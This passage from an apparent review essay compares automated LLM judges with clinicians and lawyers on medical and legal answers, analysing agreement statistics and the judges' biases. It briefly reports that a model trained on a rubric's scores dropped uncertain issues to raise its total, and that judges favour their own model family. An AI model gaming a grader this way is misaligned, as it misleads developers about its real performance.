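Experts outside medicine also disagree. Legal annotators often agree poorly, and software maintainers have rejected code that their own projects had already merged. The broadest comparison is in *GDPval*, where Patwardhan and colleagues had experts choose between a model's work and a professional's, and built an automated judge on GPT-5 to do the same.

They recorded each choice as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is then

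1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of graders and pieces of work. Two opposite choices count as 0, and a win against a tie counts as 0.5. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on this measure, and the automated judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time.

Choosing at random between two options would produce 50% agreement. Above that baseline, the judge achieves about three-quarters of the agreement that the experts do, so the five-point gap is larger than it may look. The judge did worst on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with the known tendency of models to favour their own output. For a developer using the judge to compare its models with a competitor's, that bias would matter more than the average agreement.

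Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work, the researchers point out, is easier to tell from a professional's. Part of the higher agreement comes from lopsided win rates, which make graders more likely to agree by chance. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted independently at that rate would agree 78% of the time, even if they noticed none of the same faults.

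*GDPval* also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge. The comparison excludes 12 of the 220 published tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably, including three that required running software in languages other than Python. The five-point gap therefore applies to work that is relatively easy to specify and that the judge can grade reliably.

### Whether matching the experts is enough

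Many researchers conclude from such figures that a judge is good enough once it agrees with experts as much as they agree with each other. If a developer would accept a label from any one qualified doctor, and the judge agrees with that doctor at least as closely as a second doctor would, replacing the second doctor with the judge seems to lose nothing. Borgohain and Mariathas partly share this view. They attribute GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mainly to disagreement among physicians, which limits how well any grader can score.

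HealthBench's figures suggest that a judge could agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another. If every case had exactly two graders, the macro F1 between two physicians would be about 0.68. A judge that was right on every undisputed case and divided its verdicts evenly on the disputed ones would reach about 0.84 against a single physician. These are estimates from pooled rates, and OpenAI may have averaged its figure for GPT-4.1 differently. Still, they suggest that GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, and that a better judge could do considerably better.

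Two graders can agree with an expert equally often and still make quite different errors, which is the objection to the "good enough" view. Suppose two doctors and an automated judge each mark 100 answers as pass or fail.

| Answers | Number | Doctor A | Doctor B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 70 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Emergency warning missing | 10 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
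| Borderline | 10 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Borderline | 10 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The doctors agree with each other on 80 answers, and the judge agrees with each doctor on 80. The judge passes all ten of the dangerous answers, which both doctors fail, but by the usual measure it is as good as a doctor. For some purposes it may be. For instance, if two models leave out the warning equally often, the judge can still compare them fairly on everything else.

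Adding more doctors would settle many of the borderline cases, because their differences partly cancel out. Running the judge more often would not help with the missing warnings, since it makes the same mistake each time. A model trained on the judge's scores would learn that including the warning does not raise its score. One remedy, which Borgohain and Mariathas also propose, is to report the judge's agreement separately for the cases on which experts agree. Here the judge would match the experts on 70 of those 80 cases, and all ten errors would be of the same kind.

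Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models. The groups' macro F1 against each other averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, averaged nearly as high against the two groups, at 0.759, but it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

| Pair | Macro F1 | Only the first marked it met | Only the second marked it met |
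|---|---|---|---|
| Physician group 1, physician group 2 | 0.772 | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, physician group 1 | 0.779 | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, physician group 2 | 0.738 | 4% | 22% |

The physicians' disagreements with one another go in both directions, but when GPT-5.1 disagrees with them, it is stricter more than four times out of five. Physicians may give credit for points that an answer only implies, so GPT-5.1's stricter grades aren't necessarily wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that the physicians often disagreed with one another over answers that were broadly plausible but didn't state things like emergency thresholds or limits on medication.

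GPT-5.1's strictness had a fairly small effect on model rankings. The researchers also trained a small judge on physicians' labels, and its macro F1 against the two groups averaged 0.826, higher than the groups' agreement with each other. On the full benchmark, four of this judge's top five models were also in GPT-5.1's top five. GPT-5.1 is therefore adequate for a rough ranking, but it would give a developer a much lower figure than doctors would for the share of clinical requirements a model meets.

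A judge can exceed the agreement between experts without outperforming an expert. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians gave the same label to 75.6% of the items they both graded, a macro F1 of 0.756. Nine automated judges scored between 0.795 and 0.851, but they were compared with final labels, for which a review group had resolved the physicians' disagreements. If the group kept the labels the physicians agreed on, the physicians matched the final labels on all of those items and, on average, half of the rest, or 87.8% in total. On that basis, they did at least as well as the best judge, although they had an advantage because the final labels were partly based on their own.

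An expert and a judge can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and an agreement rate still counts this as agreement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined medical answers that both a clinician and a judge had called incomplete. The judges were three older or smaller models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini also compared the judges' explanations with the clinicians', and only 24.6% of the judges' explanations fully matched the clinician's concern. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation said the answer lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

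## Judges compared with clinicians on the same answers

When a clinician and an automated judge grade identical outputs, any difference between their labels comes from the graders. Several research groups have run this comparison in dietetics, mental health and general medicine. The results depend heavily on whether the graders see a reference answer, meaning one that an exam key or similar source gives as correct.

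### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group considered 25 questions from its own field, each paired with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. The experts chose the better answer overall, compared the two answers on two narrower aspects, and briefly explained each choice. GPT-4, acting as the automated judge, did the same.

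GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of the overall choices and with the psychologists on 60%. In a second run, the researchers told it to act as an expert in the field, and agreement rose to 68% and 64%, the figures in their abstract. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Chance agreement would be 50%, and even with the expert persona, GPT-4's agreement with the experts exceeded that level by only about two-thirds as much as the experts' agreement with one another did.

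Agreement on the narrower aspects varied more:

| Aspect | Psychologists | Psychologists, expert persona | Dietitians | Dietitians, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional standards | 64% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Personalization | 67% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Educational context | 60% | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Clarity | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |

The small number of questions makes the persona's effect less certain. Every overall rate is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if each of the 25 questions counted once, so the gain in each field is apparently one question. Each aspect rate is based on about ten questions, so the fall in agreement with psychologists on clarity comes from about three questions, and most of the other changes come from one.

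The researchers also asked ten people without professional training in each field to make the overall choices. GPT-4 agreed with these lay users 80% of the time, or 76% when it had the expert persona. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that ordinary users' preferences shaped GPT-4's training. If so, a developer who checks a judge against crowd workers will overestimate how well it matches experts.

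In their written explanations, one dietitian said an answer should have warned someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet, and a psychologist called another answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 often repeated details from the question or the answers and overlooked harmful advice and missing information. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas one psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and too much information could cause unnecessary worry.

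The researchers recorded GPT-4's choice first and then asked it to justify that choice in two or three sentences, so a consideration missing from the explanation may still have affected the choice.

### Three comparisons with newer judges

GPT-4 is now several model generations old, and three studies have tested newer judges. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) used medical flashcards with one missing word or short term. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones. Both studies gave the graders a reference answer. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour et al., 2026) used Reddit posts from people seeking support, which have no single correct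 reply.

| Study | Experts | Items | Judge | Judge and experts | Experts among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | 1,000 answers to 200 questions | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine | kappa 0.694 | kappa 0.709 |
| Lasik and colleagues | 5 medical experts, after the removal of a sixth | 743 answers | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | kappa 0.649 | kappa 0.921, on 15 control items |
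| Beikzadeh and colleagues, safety | 6 clinicians | 100 pairs of replies | GPT-5 | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues, overall preference | 6 clinicians | 100 pairs of replies | GPT-5 | 70.3% | 65.5% |

In the German and psychotherapy studies, the last column compares each clinician with the majority of the others. The psychotherapy percentages leave out ties.

### When the graders see a reference answer

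The German task is close to fact-checking. If the question is which vitamin matters for blood clotting and the reference answer is "vitamin K", a grader should accept "phylloquinone", its chemical name, and reject "fat-soluble vitamins" as too vague. Five models answered each question, and the graders marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained.

Gemini 3 Flash's kappa was within 0.015 of the physicians', a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in its own figure (0.619 to 0.754). Like HealthBench's grader, it agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would. Philipp and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so a stronger judge might do better. The weakest of the nine judges, Gemma 3 4B, had a kappa of 0.327.

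Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the majority of ten physicians should be compared with the kappa of 0.709 that a single physician achieved against the majority of the other nine. Two individual physicians had an average kappa of only 0.612 with each other, and using that figure instead would make Gemini 3 Flash look better than a physician. Any competent grader will agree more often with a majority of ten than with one doctor, because the majority is steadier.

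The graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers in the full dataset. Only the two smallest models abstained on more than about 0.5% of answers, and they did so about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. A developer who used Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4 Mini and planned to send a doctor every answer the judge abstained on would therefore send none.

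It isn't clear that these judges should have abstained more. The instructions gave lack of expertise as the reason to abstain, and a model trained on texts from every specialty may lack expertise less often than a neurologist grading answers about skin disease. A better test would be whether the judges' errors cluster on the answers that physicians declined to grade, but Philipp and colleagues don't report this. The kappas also exclude abstentions, which slightly favours the physicians because they could skip answers they felt unable to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash labelled every one.

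In the Polish study, the gap between the judge's 0.649 and the experts' 0.921 looks much larger, but the experts' figure comes from only 15 control items, and the researchers calculated it after removing an expert whose labels differed from the rest. The German physicians' average of 0.612 is probably a better guide to how often two doctors agree on answers like these.

The Polish experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge passed about 83 answers that the experts had rejected and failed about 33 that they had accepted. These were about 16% of the rejected answers and 15% of the accepted ones. Because most answers were wrong, these similar error rates still raised the models' apparent accuracy from 30% to 36%.

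To find out why graders disagreed, a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The physician excluded three cases with outdated reference answers and sorted the rest into categories, though some cases fitted more than one category and others fitted none.

| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert accepted, judges rejected | Expert rejected, judges accepted |
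|---|---|---|---|
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Valid alternative reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detail than the reference answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medical term that doesn't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Real medical term with the wrong meaning | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Misspelled or wrongly written medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judges relied on overlap with the reference answer. The judges tended to pass answers that contained the expected information, even when the next sentence had an error, and to fail reasonable answers that lacked it. For example, some exam questions had asked candidates to pick the incorrect statement from a list. Without the list, a model could only make up a false statement. The experts tended to accept such replies, but the judges tended to reject them because they didn't match the key.

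The evidence that judges miss errors is stronger than the evidence that they are too strict. The expert whom the researchers had removed as an outlier supplied 13 of the 20 cases with an alternative reading, but none of the 14 cases with errors in extra content.

### When there is no reference answer

In the psychotherapy study, six licensed clinicians compared two replies to each post, one from a small language model and the other from a version of that model trained on therapeutic criteria. GPT-5 judged the same pairs, once as each of 50 simulated patients, whose profiles were based on survey responses from people who had experienced mental illness. Its label for each pair was the majority verdict.

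The clinicians voted on safety, empathy, support for self-motivated change, trust, patient autonomy, active listening and overall preference. They favoured the trained model on every criterion, but by smaller margins on safety and overall preference. The researchers report the GPT-5 judge's agreement with the clinicians only on safety and overall preference, so the study can't show whether they agree on empathy or active listening.

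GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority less often than a single clinician did on safety (71.6% versus 80.0%), but more often on overall preference (70.3% versus 65.5%). Beikzadeh and colleagues cite the overall preference result as evidence that the judge can stand in for experts.

But GPT-5 chose the trained model on every post where the clinicians' majority had an overall preference. The published figures imply that the clinicians chose it on 64 of those 91 posts, so a judge that always picked the trained model without reading the replies would also have scored 70.3%. GPT-5 disagreed with the clinicians on all 27 posts where they preferred the untrained model, and its kappa is zero. Agreement among the clinicians was barely better than chance. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends the statistic to more than two raters, was 0.048 for overall preference and 0.184 for safety. Only the safety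 ratings are consistent enough to be much of a test for GPT-5, and on those it did worse than the clinicians. Part of that gap may come from the study design, because GPT-5 judged as a patient and the clinicians judged as professionals.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges, including GPT-5, with clinicians on cases where the judges had all preferred the same answer. Medical models had written the answers, either in the role of an emergency doctor or nurse or with no medical role. For each of two tasks, the researchers picked 25 cases in which the judges preferred the answer written in the medical role and 25 in which they preferred the other answer. Three clinicians then chose between the answers and stated their confidence.

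On the first task, replying to risky questions from patients, the clinicians preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the choices they made with at least 50% confidence. The judges, who were unanimous on every case, preferred it in exactly half of the cases. If the clinicians' confident choices were spread evenly between that half and the other, they matched the judges' choices at most 72.5% of the time. Abdullahi and colleagues nevertheless say the clinicians' preference validates the judges on safety. On the second task, justifying how urgently a patient needs care, the clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their ratings, so their labels are a poor test of any judge.

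### How strong the best results are

Some studies report much higher agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies compared by agreement rate, judges matched experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it, with a median of 0.78. In another comparison of 13 studies, the median correlation between judges' and experts' scores was 0.69.

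Judges generally did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In one study, they reached 89% agreement when checking 13,290 individual statements in accounts of hospital stays. In another, agreement on mental health counselling was 73%. The medians probably overstate how well judges perform in general, because at most 36 of the 134 studies contributed to them, and researchers may be more likely to publish a validation that went well.

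Two of the reviewed studies show that a judge's good result may not hold under a different measure or test. In one, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

A panel of judges can agree with clinicians more closely than clinicians agree with one another. In *MedHELM* (2025), Bedi and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between a panel of language models and clinicians, against 0.43 between clinicians. This statistic is used for numerical scores. In its basic form it is

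variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from graders and noise).

This measure of agreement is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and near 0 if the graders' scores are unrelated. A disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 lowers it less than one between 1 and 5.

The result suggests that replacing a second clinician with the panel would not make the scores less consistent, which helps a developer who can afford only one clinician per answer. But 0.43 is low, so it was easy for the panel to beat. The panel also benefits from pooling, as a group of clinicians would. If clinicians' errors are independent, the average of three clinicians would reach about 0.53 with a fourth. Like an agreement rate, the statistic doesn't show which answers the panel got wrong.

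Pooling ratings doesn't always help automated judges as much as it helps people. In the German study, the best combination of five judges had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. One reason may be that models share mistakes. In the Polish cases, seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic made the same ones, so a vote among them would not have corrected them.

### The knowledge behind the disagreements

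Automated judges come closest to clinicians on factual knowledge, especially when they have a reference answer. In the Polish study, the judges seem to have stopped checking once they found the expected answer, and so missed errors in extra sentences. A model that knows enough medicine to sit the exam could often recognise such errors, so the failures probably don't come from a lack of knowledge. Lasik and colleagues suggest more explicit instructions, though they didn't test this. If that works, the judges were failing to apply knowledge they already had, and a developer can easily fix the problem.

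Automated judges matched experts on some **domain norms** but not others. GPT-4 generally favored answers that refer people to a professional, as the dietitians and psychologists did, and this norm appears constantly in public health advice. The Polish judges tolerated invented or misspelled medical terms much more than the experts did. An invented term suggests to a physician that the writer is unreliable, but a judge can often work out the intended meaning and award the point. A developer could add "reject non-existent medical terms" to the judge's instructions, but only after an expert had pointed out the problem.

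**Knowing what is missing** is harder to assess from these studies. Szymanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 missed gaps that the experts identified. For example, a psychologist noted that one answer didn't mention a professional, which made it seem as if a parent should carry out the activities alone. But GPT-4 is an old model, and other researchers have tested newer judges directly by removing information from clinical notes. In the Polish cases where an answer had less detail than the reference, neither the experts nor the judges were consistently stricter. The questions hadn't said how much detail to give, so the experts had to decide for themselves what counted as missing.

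Tacit judgment matters most in the mental health studies, where agreement among experts is also weakest. The psychologist who worried that an answer might overwhelm a reader who has obsessive-compulsive disorder was drawing on experience of how patients react, and no criterion in the study mentioned that risk. If an automated judge prefers the longer answer, its choice doesn't reflect this knowledge, but it will still count as correct in an agreement rate if other psychologists prefer that answer too. Researchers could show each expert's reasons to the others and ask them to vote again. If the others changed their votes, the first expert had noticed something they had missed. If they didn't, the experts may differ in clinical style, and there would be no single expert judgment for the judge to reproduce.

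## Judges compared with lawyers on the same answers

A legal text can read well and still be useless to a client. A lawyer reviewing it checks whether the provisions it cites govern the case, whether the parties followed the required procedure, whether the text leaves out an issue, and whether the result would survive an appeal. An automated judge that rewards fluent writing could miss problems with any of these.

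Even finding the right provision can take more than one step. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a question to South Korea's National Fire Agency about a building with an open-air corridor. Under the fire-safety decree, a floor is "windowless" if its usable openings cover no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area, and that status can require sprinklers. But the decree leaves the definition of floor area to a separate decree under the Building Act. An answer that cites only the fire-safety decree includes a real and relevant provision but omits the one that determines whether the corridor counts toward the floor area.

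### A Polish exam marked twice

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, take a written exam in which they have two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to three models: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The official committee of experienced Chamber members and court judges marked the models' papers. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria from the committee's documents and a 12-point answer key. A paper passes if it scores at least 50 points out of 100 and contains no fundamental error.

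Each cell below gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
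| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three papers, while GPT-4o scored each at least 35 points above the pass mark. Subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's marks would not correct them, because the committee put 29 points between the best paper and the worst, while GPT-4o put only 5 between them and ranked Claude's paper above GPT-4.1's. On GPT-4.1's paper, the marks for legal provisions and facts account for 50 of the 51 points of difference, and the marks for language differ by only one point.

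GPT-4o's written feedback was wrong in several ways. It doesn't mention that GPT-4.1's paper named a panel of several members when the case called for a single member, although the answer key covered this point. It also describes the provisions in Claude's paper as "correctly referenced", whereas the committee found that the paper cited articles that don't exist.

GPT-4o found a serious error in Bielik's paper but treated it as trivial. The case turned on Article 107 of the procurement law. One paragraph of the article requires the buyer to ask a bidder for missing documents, and another forbids adding documents later. Bielik relied on the prohibition. The committee said that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue, but GPT-4o called the error a "minor discrepancy" and still gave 28 points out of 30. Because GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight, a rubric could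 prevent this by deducting most of the marks for that error.

The marking format may have contributed, because GPT-4o had to score each criterion before it listed any faults.

Three papers and one older judge are not much to generalise from, and the committee's marks have weaknesses too. The researchers had planned a blind comparison, but the exam's confidentiality rules prevented it, so the committee knew that models had written the papers. Its members said the papers were so unlike those of human candidates that knowing this made no difference. The zeros for legal provisions also look severe, though they may reflect a rule that candidates earn nothing for repeating provisions quoted in the exam question, which the committee said GPT-4.1 and Bielik had done. No second committee marked the papers, so there is no measure of how well experts agree with each other.

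Still, prejudice against AI cannot explain citations to articles that don't exist. Like GPT-4o, the committee's members at first thought the papers looked legally sound, but they changed their minds on closer reading.

### Human rights cases and a ceiling on correlation

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested newer automated judges on freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases the Court asks whether the state interfered with expression and, if so, whether the interference was provided for by law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of recent cases from their facts, each with one of three prompts that gave different amounts of guidance.

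Three senior law students, trained in the Court's case law, scored 60 of these assessments against the Court's own reasoning. They rated each of the four steps from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it was, or 0 if the step was missing. They also rated how concise each assessment was as a whole. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same procedure.

The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

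alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a rating scale, it counts large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare each judge with the students' average.

| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Students with one another (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
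| Judges with one another (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the students' average | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with the students' average | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 with the students' average | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Raina and colleagues conclude from the comprehensiveness figures that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. They consider the students' low alpha an artefact because 87% of the students' ratings were within a point of each other. Most ratings were 4 or 5, so chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement.

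The low alpha still matters for the correlations, whatever its cause. Suppose each student's score is the true quality of the answer plus random variation, and that 0.09 is the reliability of a single student's scores. The average of three students then has a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23.

Even a judge that scored the true quality of every answer exactly could be expected to correlate with such an average at only about 0.48, the square root of the average's reliability.

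Real judges also have some random variation. Taking their agreement with one another, 0.41, as their reliability lowers the expected correlation to √0.23 × √0.41, or about 0.31, even if the judges and the students value the same things. GPT-5.5's correlation, 0.33, is about that high, and Claude Opus 4.7's is about half as high.

This calculation is rough because alpha also counts differences in leniency, which don't affect a rank correlation. On conciseness, Claude Opus 4.7's scores were about half a point below the students' and DeepSeek V4 Pro's were almost half a point above. The same calculation for conciseness predicts a correlation of about 0.15, lower than any of the three observed.

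The weak correlations therefore can't prove that the judges measure the wrong thing. They don't show that the judges are right either, and neither does the judges' agreement with one another, since models can make the same mistakes. More raters would raise the ceiling, from 0.48 to about 0.71 with ten students as consistent as these.

Averages over many answers are more informative. All three students and all three automated judges ranked the prompts in the same order, with the one written by a legal expert first. But the two groups differed over which step GPT-5.4 handled worst. The students found the most serious problems in the assessment of necessity, while the judges gave their lowest scores to legitimate aim on two of the three prompts. Necessity requires weighing the applicant's freedom against the state's reasons, so tacit judgment probably matters most there. A study with practising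 lawyers could test whether automated judges overrate this step.

### Marking against a list of issues

Agreement was much higher when the graders had a list of issues to check. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIT, a benchmark built from Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model broke each judgment into issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each, and the researchers corrected the test cases by hand. In one case, relatives claimed on an insurance policy after a death. The issues included whether the death was an accident, which depended on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external.

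The models being tested predict the court's decision from the facts. The grader then checks whether the answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. An answer earns 5 points for the correct final order, up to 2 for the share of issues it covers, and up to 3 for the share it decides correctly. If there are four issues below the main claim, an answer that gets the order right, covers three issues and decides two of them correctly scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8 out of 10.

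Seven licensed lawyers in two groups checked answers to 44 problems, which contained 300 issues in all. The two groups' scores agreed with an alpha of 0.87. The GPT and Gemini models' agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, was 0.20. Lee and colleagues found that when one judge made errors, it was usually too generous, because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right one.

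These figures probably overstate how well the strong models handle the issues themselves. Five of the 10 points depend on the final order, which is easy to check against the court's. Agreement on those points counts heavily because this version of alpha squares the differences between scores.

LEGIT also doesn't grade citations, where GPT-4o failed most badly in the Polish exam. Lee and colleagues left them out because a correct citation can be hard to recognise. They found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stand for the same rule, but each judgment cites only one or two of them.

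*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated judge on Chinese appeals, where the court can consider new evidence as well as errors in the first judgment. Models wrote the appeal judgments, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was instructed to compare them with the real rulings and score them from 0 to 5 on four criteria. Four legal experts scored a sample of 50 cases. The rank correlation between DeepSeek-V3.2's scores and the experts' was 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for the law applied and 0.45 for the facts.

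The automated judge agreed least with the experts on the facts score, the criterion most concerned with omission, since part of it depends on whether the judgment takes account of the new evidence. The verdict is the easiest to check, because a judgment that upholds a decision the real court reversed automatically gets 0, but Cohen's kappa on reversal was only 0.45. The researchers don't report how closely the experts agreed with one another on these scores, so some of the disagreement may be between experts.

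### Whether naming the issues is enough

These results suggest that a judge does well once someone has named the issues. Raina and colleagues cite further support from a benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, where judges matched experts only when given rubrics tied to passages that experts had marked in the model answers.

But in the Polish exam, GPT-4o had an answer key that named both the issues and the governing provisions. GPT-4o's age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, from about the same period, agreed well with the lawyers on LEGIT. A more likely cause is that LEGIT's judges had to decide every issue separately, while GPT-4o didn't have to give a verdict on each item in the key. It gave one mark out of 30 for legal provisions as a whole, so it didn't have to say whether the paper had the right panel.

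Lee and colleagues had the same judges mark answers on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment available. The judges agreed with one another less than when they marked issue by issue, which shows that the list of issues makes them more consistent. But no lawyers used the 0 to 10 scale, so the comparison doesn't show whether the list also brings judges closer to lawyers. A direct test would have the same judge and the same lawyers mark one set of answers both ways.

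The list also leaves the expert with much less to do. The seven lawyers spent under 13 hours in total, or about 77 seconds per issue for each group. They could work that fast because a court had already decided what the dispute was about. A lawyer reviewing a memo for a new client has no judgment to consult and has to notice missing issues without help. Even a court's list may be incomplete, because courts mostly address the arguments that the parties raised, so an answer would get no credit for a better argument that the parties missed.

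Using such a list for training can also make omissions worse. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model with LEGIT scores as the reward, its final orders and its conclusions on issues became more accurate, but it covered fewer issues. They suggest that the model learned to avoid the less certain ones. A developer who watched only the total score would see an improvement and miss the drop in coverage.

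### Norms that lawyers take for granted

Some of the disagreement in the Polish exam came from different standards for a good judgment. GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1's paper a lower mark for structure than the committee did, and its feedback listed a lack of clear section headings and undefined legal terms as faults. Courts don't normally define standard legal terms in their judgments, though these criticisms would be reasonable for a guide written for the public. The committee objected to informal abbreviations in the header, a missing date and signatures in Claude's paper, and how the papers divided the costs of the case.

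The answer key contained another norm that an outsider could easily get wrong. The hearing in the exam case took place after the legal deadline, but Polish law treats this deadline as guidance for the Chamber, so missing it has no consequences. A grader who didn't know this might reward a paper for objecting to the late hearing.

The European Court of Human Rights expects a definite conclusion at each step. In a case about material sent to a prisoner in Türkiye, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, then went on to the next step. An unlawful interference is already a violation, so GPT-5.4 should either have stopped there or found the interference lawful. Its answer received a low score for this vagueness.

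GPT-5.4 also missed a practical point in the same case. The Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts and photocopies for hidden messages. The Court stated this reason in its judgment, so a rubric could include it, although Raina and colleagues describe it as tacit knowledge. Any tacit knowledge would be in realising, before anyone has said so, that the workload of prison staff matters. The researchers don't report how the automated judges scored this answer.

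Graders can apply a norm more consistently once it is written down. LEGIT's lawyers had instructions to mark a conclusion wrong if it confused dismissing a claim on procedural grounds with rejecting it on the merits, or if it gave the wrong starting date for interest. Such instructions probably contributed to the lawyers' high agreement.

### Who did the marking

These studies are hard to compare because their human graders differed. The Polish committee marks real candidates for the post, and LEGIT used licensed lawyers. The human rights study used students with relevant training and an expert supervisor, but their low agreement doesn't show that practising human rights lawyers would disagree as much.

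In Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues' *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), three licensed Bangladeshi lawyers and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four models' answers to 50 questions from a Facebook group for legal help. Both the lawyers and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the top two places and Llama 3 70B last. The lawyers gave GPT-4.1 mini the higher average, 4.25 against 3.96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is from the same model family, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini, by 3.77 to 3.61. The lawyers' preference was statistically significant in a test that paired the scores question by question (p = 0.001), but not in one that compared all four models at once (p = 0.15).

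Gemini 2.5 Pro graded substance more harshly than the lawyers did, unlike GPT-4o in the Polish exam. Its completeness scores averaged about 2.6, compared with the lawyers' 3.7. The lawyers may have made allowances for the five-sentence limit on the models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clarity about 0.4 points higher than the lawyers did. Developers therefore can't assume that automated judges are always too lenient on legal work.

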